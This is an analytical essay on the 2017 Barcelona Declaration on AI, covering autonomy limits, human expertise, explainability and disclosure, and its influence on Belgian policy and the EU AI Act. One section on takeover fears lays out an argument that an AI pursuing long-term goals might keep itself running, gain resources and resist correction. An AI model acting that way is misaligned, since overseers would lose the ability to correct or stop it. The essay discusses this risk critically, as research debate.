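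Germany's parliament put two of the rules into law in 2021, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021). If a driverless car cannot avoid an accident, it must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law also requires a human supervisor who can switch the car off from outside. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a safe stop. Owners must carry liability insurance for the supervisor. These provisions come close to satisfying point 7, because engineers can build most of them and each gives somebody a definite duty.

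Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, found the law less detailed on unavoidable crashes than the commission's rules. For example, it doesn't settle whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian who is obeying the law. The commission, on which Lütge had served, doubted that anyone could program a choice between two lives in an ethically unquestionable way.

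### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and later resumed them, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

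Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California was too strict by the German commission's test, which would license automated driving if it causes less harm than human driving and would tolerate the remaining risks.

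There are two reasons to doubt this. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and stopped them in May, so freeways probably account for few of the 270 million miles. The injury figures also don't count a car that drives through a closure and narrowly misses a road worker. The German rules also suggest limiting automated cars to traffic environments they can handle, which is roughly what the ban does.

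The freeway incidents also expose a weakness in point 7. A rule against entering a closed road is clear, uncontroversial and easy for developers to write down. The cars still broke it, probably because they failed to recognise the closure or what it required. Clear rules are of limited use if a system cannot detect when they apply, so constrained autonomy depends heavily on the testing in point 4. Responsibility was simpler to assign, since Waymo held the permit and the regulator restricted it.

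### Agents without bodies

The signatories wrote that AI systems can act on their decisions in the real world "when they are embedded in physical systems". This was too narrow even in 2018, when Google Duplex could commit a customer to a restaurant reservation without having a physical body.

Suppose a company lets a software agent pay its suppliers, and a forged invoice leads the agent to send 40,000 euros to a criminal. Some of the German provisions would work well for such an agent. Just as a car may drive only in an approved area, the agent could have a list of approved accounts and a limit on each payment. The bank could enforce both restrictions regardless of what the agent did.

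Other parts of the declaration apply poorly to software agents. A supervisor can watch a car but may not be able to review hundreds of payments an hour carefully. A car can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. Responsibility is also less clear. The model's developer, the firm that built the agent and the company that used it and gave it access to the account all contributed to the loss, which fell on that last company. The signatories said only that responsibility needs clarifying, as it does for "all products".

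### The fear of machines taking over

Point 7 raises the question of whether autonomous AI will overtake humans and assigns some of these worries to science fiction. The authors' 2018 commentary says that a takeover seems far-fetched "to researchers in the field". It gives no separate argument for this, but the view fits their low expectations of AI's progress, since a takeover would be a long way off if general intelligence was. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, López de Mántaras also stressed that a machine would need a body to reach general intelligence.

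The case for taking the risk seriously requires neither a body nor hostility:

1. A system that pursues almost any long-term goal does better if it keeps running and gains resources.
2. Developers cannot reliably check what goals a trained system has acquired.
3. A capable enough system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction, and people might notice too late.

Tadepalli mentions one route, in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself persuades people to act for it. The first step is probably the weakest, because it assumes that systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods. Progress in language models, which have no bodies, has weakened the authors' reply more than it has proved this argument.

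The declaration was also wrong about other AI researchers' views. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al.) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, before the Barcelona meeting. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These numbers are weak evidence about the risk itself, since nobody has a tested method for estimating it, but they show that many researchers didn't consider it far-fetched.

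### From dependence to a duty to teach

In Point 8, the signatories wrote that companies that had dismissed employees and replaced them with AI had made "a very serious mistake". They argued that all AI depends on human intelligence, because its knowledge comes either from experts or from records of what people do. They concluded that people should keep teaching, developing and exercising human expertise.

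The premise was too broad. In October 2017, seven months after the declaration, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. When a computer can check the result, a system can learn a great deal without new human examples.

The conclusion also needs more support. A system trained on the work of past radiologists doesn't obviously need new ones unless diseases, equipment or treatments change. They do change, so the argument holds for medicine as a whole. But a single hospital can save money by training nobody and relying on expertise that other hospitals pay for. Appealing to employers' good sense won't solve this problem, because an employer may profit from a decision that is a mistake for society.

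As evidence that machines did not reduce employment, the authors cited a study of several hundred small and medium-sized Catalan firms from 2002 to 2014 and a German study covering 2011 to 2016. Both associated automation with more and better-paid jobs. But a firm that automates may grow by taking customers from a competitor, and a study of individual firms can miss the jobs lost at that competitor. Both periods also ended before language models could do much office work. The authors' advice to look at how jobs change, as well as how many there are, is more useful than these figures.

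### The pathologist and the machine

Steels and López de Mántaras take their main example of people and machines working together from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). The task was to find cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using images of tissue slides. Steels and López de Mántaras reported an error of 3.4% for a top pathologist, 7.5% for the deep learning system and 0.52% for the two together.

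Wang and colleagues measured AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The "error" is 100% minus the AUC, not the percentage of slides misread. The comparison involved one pathologist and 130 test slides, not several hundred. If 50 of those slides had contained cancer, there would have been 4,000 pairs to compare, and one cancerous slide with a score below every healthy one would have added two percentage points to the error. A few slides could therefore account for most of the improvement.

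The combination worked because the pathologist and the machine tended to make different mistakes, so the machine could help even though it was weaker. In March 2017, the month of the declaration, *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues, 2017) reported that a system working alone had reached an AUC above 97% on the same test set, compared with the pathologist's 96.6%. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists a Harvard and MIT system at 99.4%, almost level with the earlier combination's 99.5%. By the time the declaration presented the combination as an example of teamwork, a machine alone could do practically as well on this test.

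### Keeping expertise when machines are better

The signatories also wrote that human expertise "still far outstrips" AI in almost any area, particularly in cases unlike the training data. This is no longer true in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The problem was still open, so the model's training data could not have contained the solution.

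Human expertise is worth keeping even if AI performs better. Nine outside mathematicians verified the OpenAI proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Proof-checking software can take over much of that work, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the original question. Most professions have no such software. A patient who wants to challenge an AI diagnosis needs a doctor who can form an independent opinion, and a hospital needs staff who can work when the system fails.

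People can lose such skills while still in their jobs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI in some bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, an employer needs to give its staff regular practice without AI, as well as keep them in their jobs, to satisfy point 8.

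## Reception and influence on European guidelines and law

Evidence that the declaration influenced a later document could take several forms. The later document may cite it. Someone may have worked on both, which shows that influence was possible but not that it happened. The two may also simply agree, but this is weak evidence because dozens of groups published AI principles between 2016 and 2019, and almost any two of them overlap.

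### What the authors claimed

In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, Steels and López de Mántaras write that the declaration gave "additional impetus" to governments and lawmakers in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and the UK. They name one report for each country. The Dutch one came from the Rathenau Institute, which advises parliament on technology, and the British one from a House of Lords committee. But Microsoft published the Danish report, and Steels himself edited the Belgian one for the Royal Flemish Academy. The paper cites no passage in any of the four reports that mentions the declaration.

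They also mention discussions at AI schools and a hearing at the European Commission's political strategy centre, an in-house think tank. A list of Steels's talks published by Barcelona's Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) fits both claims. Steels spoke at a spring school in Günne, Germany, the day after the Barcelona meeting, and at the Commission on 27 March 2018 about a European strategy for AI. The Commission published its own strategy four weeks later, so the talk probably came too late to change much. He had also attended a Commission consultation on AI in January 2017, so the Commission's interest in his views predated the declaration.

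### The Belgian Senate

The best evidence of uptake comes from Belgium, where a Senate session on 24 May 2018 opened an inquiry into the digital "smart society". The inquiry's final report, *Les retombées, les opportunités, les potentialités et les risques* (2019), summarises the declaration in six principles and cites the 2018 paper.

The senators also used the declaration in their first recommendation, a list of ten guiding principles for AI. Six of the ten probably come from the declaration, although a footnote credits it only for "humanity". These six are prudence, reliability, justification and transparency, responsibility, limited autonomy and humanity, and the Barcelona organisers' short version of the declaration has nearly the same labels in the same order. The senators took most of the other principles from the French data protection authority and the Asilomar principles. In a later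 recommendation, they asked the federal government to organise its AI policy around the whole list, but the recommendations were not binding.

The Senate's report is much weaker evidence of influence elsewhere. One footnote says that the declaration led to public initiatives in the four countries, and that the High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission appointed in 2018, can be considered an "emanation" of it. The footnote relies on the authors' own paper, where they had claimed only an added impetus and had mentioned the expert group as a separate development. Steels had also testified to the senators on 21 January 2019, two months before the report. The authors' claim had come back to them in a stronger form, now with a parliament's name on it. (The senators also misdated the declaration to 2016.)

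The declaration's link to Spain's AI strategy is weaker. Steels spoke in Granada on 4 March 2019 at the presentation of Spain's research strategy for AI. The invitation shows that the hosts valued his opinion, but not that the declaration shaped the strategy. Steels also built on the declaration in a discussion paper that included another invitation to sign it. The paper kept the declaration in circulation, but because it was his own work, it is little evidence of how others received the declaration.

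### Missing from two surveys

By 2019 researchers were collecting and comparing AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents, and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch listed 167 in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020). The Barcelona Declaration is in neither collection, though both include the Asilomar principles and a manifesto from a Dutch special interest group on AI, which is a similar kind of text to the Declaration.

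Jobin and colleagues started from four web pages that collect links to guidelines. They then went through up to 200 Google results for each of six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked the references of every document they had accepted. The reference check produced 17 of the 84 documents. They accepted only documents that institutions had issued in one of five languages. The declaration is in English, but it came from the participants in a meeting, and its title contains none of the words "principles", "guidelines" or "ethical", so the team may have missed or rejected it. If many of the accepted documents had cited the declaration, the team would probably have found it through the reference check, but they could still have rejected it under the rule about institutions.

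AlgorithmWatch's omission of the declaration is harder to explain that way. Its inventory relied on contributors and stayed open to submissions until April 2024. It was not strict about who had issued a text: it lists an oath with no organisation behind it and principles from the self-declared republic of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius. The declaration would almost certainly have qualified. Apparently nobody got it onto the list in about five years, even though Steels and López de Mántaras had published their paper partly to make the declaration better known.

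Both omissions suggest that the declaration was not well known among people who compared AI guidelines professionally. They do not show that lawmakers ignored it, since the Belgian senators plainly read it.

### The Commission's experts

The route from ethical principles to European law is fairly well documented, and the declaration doesn't appear on it.

In a 2018 statement on AI, the European Group on Ethics (EGE), which advises the Commission, warned of a "patchwork of disparate initiatives" and called for a common ethical and legal framework (EGE, 2018). The group based its proposed principles on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas the Barcelona signatories drew on their experience of building AI systems. The two texts still make some of the same demands. According to Jobin and colleagues, the EGE treated people interacting with an AI system without knowing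 it is one as a matter of human dignity. The Barcelona signatories had objected to this because it helps fraudsters and propagandists.

Later in 2018 AI4People, a group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, condensed 47 principles from six documents into five principles. The documents were the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE's programme, the EGE's statement, the House of Lords report and the tenets of the Partnership on AI. AI4People wanted recent texts from authoritative organisations of at least national scope. The Barcelona Declaration, which came from a single meeting, was not included and might not have met that standard.

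The High-Level Expert Group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The 52 experts wrote that they were building on the EGE's work. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. European lawmakers referred to these guidelines in the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

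Francesca Rossi is the clearest personal link between the declaration and later European guidelines. She spoke in Barcelona on good practice in developing AI, then served on both AI4People's scientific committee and the High-Level Expert Group. She could have carried the declaration's ideas into either group. But she also advised the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, and worked on AI ethics at IBM, so she would have known most of these ideas without the Barcelona meeting.

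### The declaration and the AI Act compared

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for uses it calls high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and predicting whether someone will reoffend. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, Parliament and the member states reached a deal on a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which delays these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses like those above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

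| Demand | Declaration (2017) | Expert group's guidelines (2019) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | A public agency validates AI applications before widespread use | Developers test their systems and assess themselves with a checklist | Article 43: makers show that high-risk systems meet the rules, often by checking themselves; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explanation | People can understand a decision and challenge it; otherwise no widespread use | People can demand a suitable explanation when AI affects them significantly, and can get redress | Article 86: people can ask what part a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were; in practice probably from December 2027 |
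| Disclosure of AI | People always know whether they are dealing with AI and can trace who is responsible | AI systems do not present themselves as human | Article 50: providers inform people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and mark generated content; from August 2026, with some extra months for marking by older systems |
| Human oversight | Clear rules limit what autonomous systems may do | People can oversee a system and decide when to use it | Article 14: people can monitor, override and stop high-risk systems; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
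| Liability | The law makes clear who is responsible for failures | Left mostly to existing law | No rules on compensation; a separate directive covers defective software from 9 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act matches the declaration most closely on disclosure. Google Duplex, the system that phoned restaurants without saying it was a program, would now have to identify itself in Europe. The law is weaker on tracing who is responsible. Systems meant to influence elections count as high-risk, so their makers will have to register them in an EU database, but propagandists who already hide behind false accounts are unlikely to do so.

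The AI Act's approval requirements fall well short of the declaration's. For most listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the maker checks its own system against the rules. Medical AI often gets an outside check because European law already required one for many medical devices. This partly meets the signatories' demands for medicine, which they had singled out.

The declaration and the EU's AI Act differ most in principle on explanation. The declaration would have kept systems out of widespread use until they could explain their decisions, whereas the Act lets an organisation use an opaque system and account for the decision afterwards. Of the declaration's examples, the Act's high-risk list includes loans, the risk of reoffending, and life and health insurance, but not ordinary tax administration.

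The General Data Protection Regulation already lets people contest important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as a bank program's rejection of an applicant. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the related right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was refused a cheap mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that the company could show how different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the contrastive explanation that Steels and López de Mántaras recommended in 2018, although many others had recommended it too.

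The AI Act's rules on human oversight are more detailed than the declaration's demand for limits on autonomy, but they don't cover its main examples, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Most of the Act doesn't apply to cars, which have their own approval rules, and the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

The signatories wanted liability for AI to be as clear as it is for other products, and the EU has largely treated AI as another product. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, leaving the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a company whose software agent paid a forged invoice or a customer wrongly refused a loan.

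### The robotics agency

The European Parliament had no power to create the robotics agency that the signatories hoped would approve AI systems. In its resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the Commission to "consider the designation" of an agency that would give public bodies technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. In 2018 the authors still described the agency's task as certification, but Parliament had mainly wanted an adviser that might also keep a register of advanced robots.

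The Commission never set up the agency. In 2019 the Belgian Senate was still urging the federal government to press for one whose members would include ethicists, religious leaders and consumer groups. The AI Act instead created an AI Office inside the Commission to supervise the makers of general-purpose models, and left most other enforcement to national authorities. Spain set up a dedicated enforcement agency in A Coruña. This arrangement looks a little like the declaration's "network of agencies", but these authorities mostly police systems already on the market, whereas the signatories wanted an authority that would approve systems before they got there.

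### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration's most obvious gaps are privacy and non-discrimination. Jobin and colleagues found justice or fairness in 68 of their 84 documents, second only to transparency with 73, and privacy in 47. The declaration includes the right to challenge a decision, which they counted under justice, but it never mentions bias, discrimination or personal data.

The organisers knew about the problems of privacy and bias. According to their workshop programme, many commercial applications ignored privacy to get enough data for statistical learning. Their 2018 paper describes recruitment filters that reinforce gender and class biases, and parole tools with unacceptable biases. They may have thought that the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU had already passed, took care of privacy, but that explanation works less well for bias.

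The declaration's other principles don't make up for its omission of fairness. A bank could test its lending program thoroughly, disclose that it is a program and give each applicant an accurate reason for a refusal, while still turning down more women than equally creditworthy men. Finding that pattern requires comparing results across groups, as ProPublica's journalists did with COMPAS scores, which the declaration doesn't require. The High-Level Expert Group made fairness one of its seven requirements, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias.

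The declaration was also unusual in giving the upkeep of human expertise its own principle. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, they cite only one, from the IEEE, for treating lost skills as a harm. The AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and requires makers to help those people avoid relying too readily on the output. But it imposes no general duty to keep training people in work that machines have taken over. Few other texts made the same demand, so the declaration's influence would most likely be visible here if it had been a major source for European law.

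### Principles that nobody enforces

Critics of AI ethics in these years complained that anyone could sign a list of principles and carry on as before. AlgorithmWatch found that only a few guidelines in its inventory included any means of oversight or enforcement. It also cited the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who described a growing suspicion of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt ethical language to avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the High-Level Expert Group, made the same charge against the group in 2019. He wrote that it had only four ethicists and had removed the term "red lines" for uses of AI that should never be allowed.

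In their report, which drew on the declaration, the Belgian senators similarly concluded that a non-binding ethical charter would not adequately protect human rights. They proposed that the EU refuse to admit products that failed its criteria.

The complaint applies to the declaration as a code of conduct, since someone who signed it in March 2017 and then released an untested system would have risked embarrassment at most.

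The charge of ethics washing does not fit the declaration, because its signatories asked for law, including an approval authority and perhaps compulsory watermarks, whereas companies accused of ethics washing wanted principles in place of law. In their 2018 paper, Steels and López de Mántaras also wanted disclosure to be a legal duty and preferred European rules on autonomy to separate national ones. They conceded that no set of rules could stop unscrupulous people, and wanted designers and users held accountable.

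The Barcelona Declaration doesn't specify who should investigate violations, what the penalties should be or what anyone should do before laws were in place. Under the AI Act, however, a company that lets a chatbot pass for human in Europe can now be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.
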